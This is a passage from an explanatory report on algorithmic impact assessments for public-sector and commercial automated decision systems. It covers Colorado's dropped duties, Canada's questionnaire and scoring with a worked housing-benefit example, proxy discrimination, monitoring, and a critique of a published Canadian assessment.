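But the evidence from AI systems doesn't show that companies generally respond this way. Lenders worked under disparate impact rules for decades, but some of their modellers refused to accept any loss of accuracy. Upstart and pymetrics had both let outsiders test their models, but the models still produced disparities. Some recent language models favour women and Black applicants in experiments, but nobody has shown that fear of liability caused this.

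The complaint that the duties were vague has better support. The 2024 act did not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap was acceptable. Measures of fairness can conflict, so a system that passed one reasonable test could fail another. A lender with a compliance department can hire experts to help choose and defend a test, but a firm with 60 employees may struggle. The exemption for smaller firms would have helped, but it did not cover those that trained a system on their own data.

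The size of the burden is unknown. Crenshaw complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses. The criticism is reasonable, but it also means the department's record contains no figures showing that the burden is excessive.

### Would anyone look for proxies without it?

Supporters of disparate impact law can argue that banning only intentional discrimination discourages companies from testing their systems. Comparing results across groups creates a record of what a company knew, and the company may have to explain why it kept the system. If it never makes the comparison, it has little reason to worry, because nobody can show that it knew about a disparity. Its lawyers could therefore sensibly advise it not to test. Liability for effects weakens this incentive, because a company can lose a case even if it didn't know about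 the disparity.

The best evidence that legal pressure leads companies to test their models comes from lending, where interviews suggest that regulators' examinations were the main reason for testing. Nobody has yet measured whether lenders test less since the federal rules changed. Some organizations would test even without legal liability. Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model, and the manufacturer of the hospital score helped to correct it.

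Liability is not always enough, either. Indirect discrimination was already unlawful in the Netherlands in 2019, when the student grants agency, DUO, checked its formula only for direct discrimination. A specific duty to assess effects, like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, might have led DUO to check for indirect discrimination as well. But without a check by someone outside the agency, DUO might have just stated on a form that the formula did not use ethnicity.

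## Checklists for design, development and deployment

Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments before any company had to complete one, so nobody knows whether it would have led companies to test their systems. Canada offers better evidence, because its federal departments have had a similar requirement since 2019 and must publish the results.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current form, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. A department completes it at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department publishes the second version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the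 system's functions or scope change. Systems that were already running had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada.

Many of the questions in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) concern the people whose cases the system handles. A department completing the assessment states whether the programme serves "equity denied groups", what share of clients the system will cover, and whether some groups will suffer its worst effects. It also states whether it has checked the system's performance across client characteristics such as gender, age, race and disability. If it found differences, it must say whether they are justified.

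The form then measures potential harm by three criteria:

- Severity is how strongly the decision could affect someone. The department chooses one of four ratings, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". It does this separately for rights and freedoms; for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; for health and well-being; and for economic interests.
- Duration is how long the effects could last, with answers that range from brief to perpetual.
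- Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the effects, with answers that range from "reversible" to "irreversible".

An adverse impact ratio contains none of this information. The question about reversibility concerns whether the effects of a decision can be reversed, which is a stricter test than whether the decision can be. A department that wrongly refuses someone housing money can reverse the refusal three months later and pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

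Equality shares one rating with dignity, privacy and autonomy, so a reader who sees "moderate impact" can't tell whether the department expected a gap between groups or an effect on privacy.

### Scoring an invented benefits system

Suppose a department wants a model to approve or refuse applications for an emergency housing payment, with no caseworker involved. Some refused applicants could lose their homes, so the department rates the economic impact as high and the effects as difficult to reverse. The maximum scores in this table are the real ones, and the department's scores are invented:

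| Risk area | Department's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 11 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 93 | 169 |

The department works out the impact level as follows:

1. Divide the raw score by the maximum. Here 93 out of 169 is 55%. Level 1 runs up to 25%, Level 2 from 26% to 50%, Level 3 from 51% to 75%, and Level 4 from 76%. The system starts at Level 3.
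2. Calculate the mitigation score as a share of its maximum. The department earns 60 of the 77 points available for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, which is 78%.
3. If that share is at least 80%, deduct 15% from the raw score. The department falls just short, so the system stays at Level 3.

With two more mitigation points, perhaps for publishing documents it already has, the department would reach 80.5% of the available mitigation points. Its score would drop from 93 to 79, which is 47% of the maximum, and the system would move to Level 2. The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 60 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the same deduction as one with 77.

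The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary. A system with a raw score of 70% would drop to 59.5% and remain at Level 3.

### What each level requires

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches further duties to each level. These were among the main ones in the version that applied in March 2025:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
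|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Public notice that the system is in use | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the housing example, the two extra mitigation points would therefore determine whether the model could refuse applicants on its own. That is a large consequence for a small difference in a score that the department calculates itself.

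Peer review is the main check on the department's own answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that every system at Level 2 or above needs a peer review. The reviewers can be officials, academics, outside vendors or researchers from civil society groups. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

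At every level, a department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Amendments drafted in 2024 require the department to approve the assessment as well as complete it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

### What the score rewards

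The score combines how badly a system could hurt people with how complicated it is to run. The questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and nothing in any other area would reach only 31%, which is Level 2. A simple points formula like the one DUO used for Dutch students could therefore do serious harm without getting a high score, because it would get few points in the other areas.

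Letting the worst harm rating set a minimum level would be safer. For example, if a department said the effects could be severe and irreversible, the system would start at Level 3 no matter how few databases it used. The total score could raise the level but not lower it.

The mitigation score has a similar weakness. Consultation is worth at most 10 of its 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 points (87%) and get the full deduction.

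The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But it is lax for risk questions, because a department that has never looked into a risk gets the same points as one that has investigated and found it to be low. The rule is especially bad for proxy discrimination, because agencies often hold no data on their clients' race.

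### Design: what to predict and whom to ask

Dropping or redesigning a system costs a department least before it has bought or built anything. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is the first part of a three-part form. It is headed "Should we deploy this AI?", and officials complete it before procurement or development. The second part covers the vendor, including its bias testing and training data, and the third turns the earlier commitments into a plan for running the system. New Zealand agencies use data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, which likewise tells them to start early and to involve people from several disciplines.

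The early questions in Canada's form are about the system's purpose. The department states which client needs the system will address, whether there are alternatives that don't involve automation, and what would happen without the system. These questions are sensible, but none covers whether the outcome the model predicts is a fair stand-in for what the department cares about. The developers of the hospital risk score could have answered them all well without justifying their choice to predict cost instead of need.

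In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) propose that every audit identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, which proxies they used, and why those proxies represent the underlying social goal.

In the housing example, the goal is to help people who would otherwise lose their homes. The model would probably learn from caseworkers' past approvals, which also depend on who had help with the application and who kept their paperwork. If the form required an explanation of the target, the department would have to say how past approvals differ from need. It could then ask several experienced caseworkers to judge need in a sample of old applications and compare their judgements with the recorded decisions for each group.

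The department also has to identify the affected stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests a system's decisions affect, whether or not they use it. For the housing payment, these include applicants' children, landlords, and the charities that shelter people after an eviction. In Microsoft's 2022 impact assessment template, teams list the stakeholders and then the possible benefits and harms for each, which makes omissions easier to spot than a single box for "impacts" would.

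Canada's form also includes the question "Will you consult with the clients that will be most impacted by the system?" A separate question covers clients or communities that the system will harm. A department that answers no must explain why, but it can still go ahead. The EU's AI Act is no stricter. As Ragnedda and Ruiu point out, it only encourages the involvement of affected groups "where appropriate". The EU's voluntary Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, published in 2020, suggests that developers consult affected communities about how to define fairness, which is more useful than a general request for views.

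The timing of a consultation matters as much as whether it happens, because people may object to the whole system, as benefit recipients' representatives did in Amsterdam. Canadian departments must state at which stage they consulted each group and how they dealt with any concerns. Readers can therefore see whether a department consulted people while it could still change its plans.

### Development: proxies, measures and limits

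Once a team has chosen its data, it can start to look for proxies. Canadian departments must state whether they have evaluated which variables "could be proxies for protected characteristics". They then describe the characteristics, the risks and what they did about them, or explain why they haven't done the evaluation.

The question is useful because DUO, for example, overlooked this. But the form doesn't define a proxy or specify how strong a link has to be, so two departments with different definitions could give opposite answers about the same postcode data.

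Other official guides vary in how directly they deal with proxies:

| Guide or rule | Proxies | Numerical limit on gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Department states whether it has evaluated them | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Not mentioned | None |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Advises testing for them | None |
| New York's hiring audits | Not examined | None, but employers must publish ratios |
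| Colorado's draft insurance test | Tests external data for them | 5 percentage points for approvals, 5% for premiums |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. These companies include those that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Each organisation must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu see the delay as a chance to improve the assessment.

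The US Blueprint was never binding, but in March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to check whether their models could use other attributes as proxies for protected ones. The memo that replaced this guidance in April 2025 kept impact assessments, testing and monitoring for "high-impact" systems but dropped the instruction to check for proxies.

A general questionnaire can reasonably omit a numerical limit, because a single number for every system would repeat the problems of the four-fifths rule, which suits some decisions much better than others. But a form could require each team to choose its own measure and limit and record them before seeing the results. Otherwise a team can calculate several measures and report the one on which its model does best. On Canada's form, departments only have to describe the metrics they used.

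*Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (Cofone, 2026) suggests making part of this compulsory in Canada. Privacy assessments would have to check whether an AI system is accurate and free of "disparate error rates across demographic groups". This would improve on assessments that cover only how an agency collects and stores data. It would also commit every agency to equal error rates, which often conflict with calibration, so an agency would need room to explain why it had accepted unequal rates.

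A team can make its answers much more useful without any change to the form. For the housing payment, they might look like this:

| Topic | An answer nobody can check | An answer somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | "We reviewed the variables and found no concerns." | "We compared postcode and household size with ethnicity in a voluntary survey of 4,000 applicants, then retrained the model without each. Results attached." |
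| Fairness | "The model treats all applicants the same." | "Among eligible applicants, the share wrongly refused may differ by no more than 3 percentage points between groups. We set this limit before testing." |
| Monitoring | "We will review performance regularly." | "Every month, caseworkers will decide 200 randomly chosen applications without seeing the model's answer." |

The answers on the right take more work, and they could embarrass the department if the model fails. They also give a peer reviewer something to examine.

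### Deployment: monitoring, retests and appeals

Before launch, a Canadian department states whether it has monitoring to detect changes in the system's performance, and whether it has a process for updating the system in response. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases, operates in a quickly changing environment, or is at Level 3 or 4. The Secretariat doesn't specify what result should trigger a retest, so the department has to choose one.

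A trigger is useful only if the department has enough cases to detect the problem. Suppose the housing model wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants in group A and 13% in group B. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the department would need about 1,800 eligible applicants from each group whose cases a caseworker had decided independently. If it could check only 300 from group B each quarter, collecting enough cases would take a year and a half. With 300 from each group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

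The department could deal with this by setting two triggers. A gap of 8 points or more in any quarter would stop automatic refusals at once, while a smaller gap would lead to a retest when enough cases had accumulated. The department would also have to keep sending some applications to caseworkers at random, because if the model made every decision, there would be no independent record of whom it wrongly refused.

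Several of the form's less prominent questions could help people after something has gone wrong. Departments state whether they log every change to the model, record which version made each decision, and note when staff overrode it. With these records, a department that finds a fault in one version can trace the people refused by that version and reopen their cases. The override records may also reveal the fault, for instance if caseworkers reverse refusals far more often for one group than for another.

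Another question is whether clients can challenge a decision. Appeals are essential for someone whose case the system got wrong, but they are a poor way to monitor outcomes across groups. People who appeal may differ from those who don't, for example in how well they know the rules or speak the official languages. If one group rarely appeals, its low number of successful appeals doesn't show that the model treats it well.

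### A completed assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one department answered an earlier version of the questions. The department recalculates unemployment benefits when it receives new information about a claim. This produces about 300,000 pieces of work a year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the cases with no expected change and concentrate on the others.

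The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level 1. It received 12 of those points because it used personal information, drew data from several sources and connected to other IT systems. The department chose the mildest answer to all six questions about how severe, lasting and reversible the effects on people would be, so those questions added 6 points in total.

Some of those mild ratings are plausible. The model dealt with claims that had already ended or gone dormant, so a mistake wouldn't usually interrupt anyone's current income. But the department itself identified the worst case as closing the claim of someone entitled to a higher benefit, and it didn't say how much money that person might lose.

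The explanations are weaker than the ratings. The department answered six different questions with the same paragraph about easing officers' workload. One question was why the model would have little effect on people's rights, and another was why it would have little effect on their equality and dignity. A smaller workload benefits the department, but it doesn't explain why the effect on people would be small.

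The department's only accuracy figure is ambiguous. It wrote that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" need none, in which case staff would wrongly close 1,000 of every 10,000 claims with that label. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, which doesn't show how many other claims it wrongly labels "no change". The department gave no separate figures for different groups.

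It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many had recently lost their jobs. It had consulted nobody outside government and had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's standard method for examining how a policy affects people of different sexes and backgrounds. The published questions didn't mention proxies, but the newer wording does.

The best safeguard was a plan for staff to check a random sample of the cases that the model marked as unchanged. These checks could show how often the model is wrong, and also which groups its errors affect if the department had data on its clients' groups. The assessment doesn't give the number of checks or any results. Officers would also recalculate a claim if the client got in touch, but Level 1 systems don't require a public notice, so a client might not know there was anything to ask about.

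### Paperwork or a public record

This assessment supports the criticism that a department can complete the form without learning much about its system. The department that wants the system also scores it, and a lower score means fewer duties. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early critics' concerns that a questionnaire is a limited way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. At that time, the only assessment submitted had come from the Treasury Board itself.

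Compliance has improved since then, although the assessments have not necessarily become better. By August 2024, the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans had assessed systems, and so had the federal police, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The Treasury Board's staff call the form a work in progress and had revised its questions and scoring several times by then.

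*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, first released in November 2025. The study covered all 409 entries, and 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described what the tools could do but included little about how staff used their discretion, what training they needed or how uncertain the outputs were. The paper warns that such a register can become a "performative compliance exercise" that lets people see a system without giving them a way to challenge it. The criticism applies only partly to the impact assessments, which do cover overrides, training and appeals, although readers learn little from a yes or no on those subjects.

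Assessments can also come too late to change anything. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of impact assessment, found that several studies identified late timing as a problem because officials had already made the main policy decisions. Some health assessments never reached decision-makers because they weren't finished in time. Canada's requirement to complete the form at the start of the design phase is a reasonable response, and some departments publish that early version. For example, in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, Public Services and Procurement Canada rated an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases as Level 2 while it was still a prototype. Even so, a department that has already announced and funded a system is unlikely to abandon it because of a questionnaire.

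The best reply to these criticisms is that outsiders can check a published form. The weaknesses in the unemployment benefits assessment are visible because the department had to publish its answers. Under Colorado's 2024 act, which kept assessments from the public, the same repeated paragraph could have gone unnoticed.

Outsiders do read the Canadian assessments. Immigration News Canada, a small news site, used one from November 2025 to explain to students how the immigration department planned to automate part of its decisions on study permit extensions. The model would approve routine eligibility requirements automatically and leave complex cases to officers. Applicants could hardly have learned this from a decision letter. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* also uses a trial in British healthcare to argue that assessments are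 useful for accountability, though the institute helped run the trial and so has a stake in the idea.

This is evidence that assessments make systems more visible, but showing that they make systems fairer would require comparing group outcomes before and after a department completed one, or between similar systems with and without an assessment. Publication would help much more if the form included test results. A department could attach its outcome figures for each group, the number of cases behind them and the limit it had set, so that reviewers could dispute its conclusions as well as its wording.

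A good assessment could also serve more than one organisation. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reviewed pilots of its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which starts with the reasons for using an algorithm at all. The review recommended that public bodies coordinate their assessments, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. If one municipality found that an input acted as a proxy for ethnicity, the others could check their own data for the same problem.
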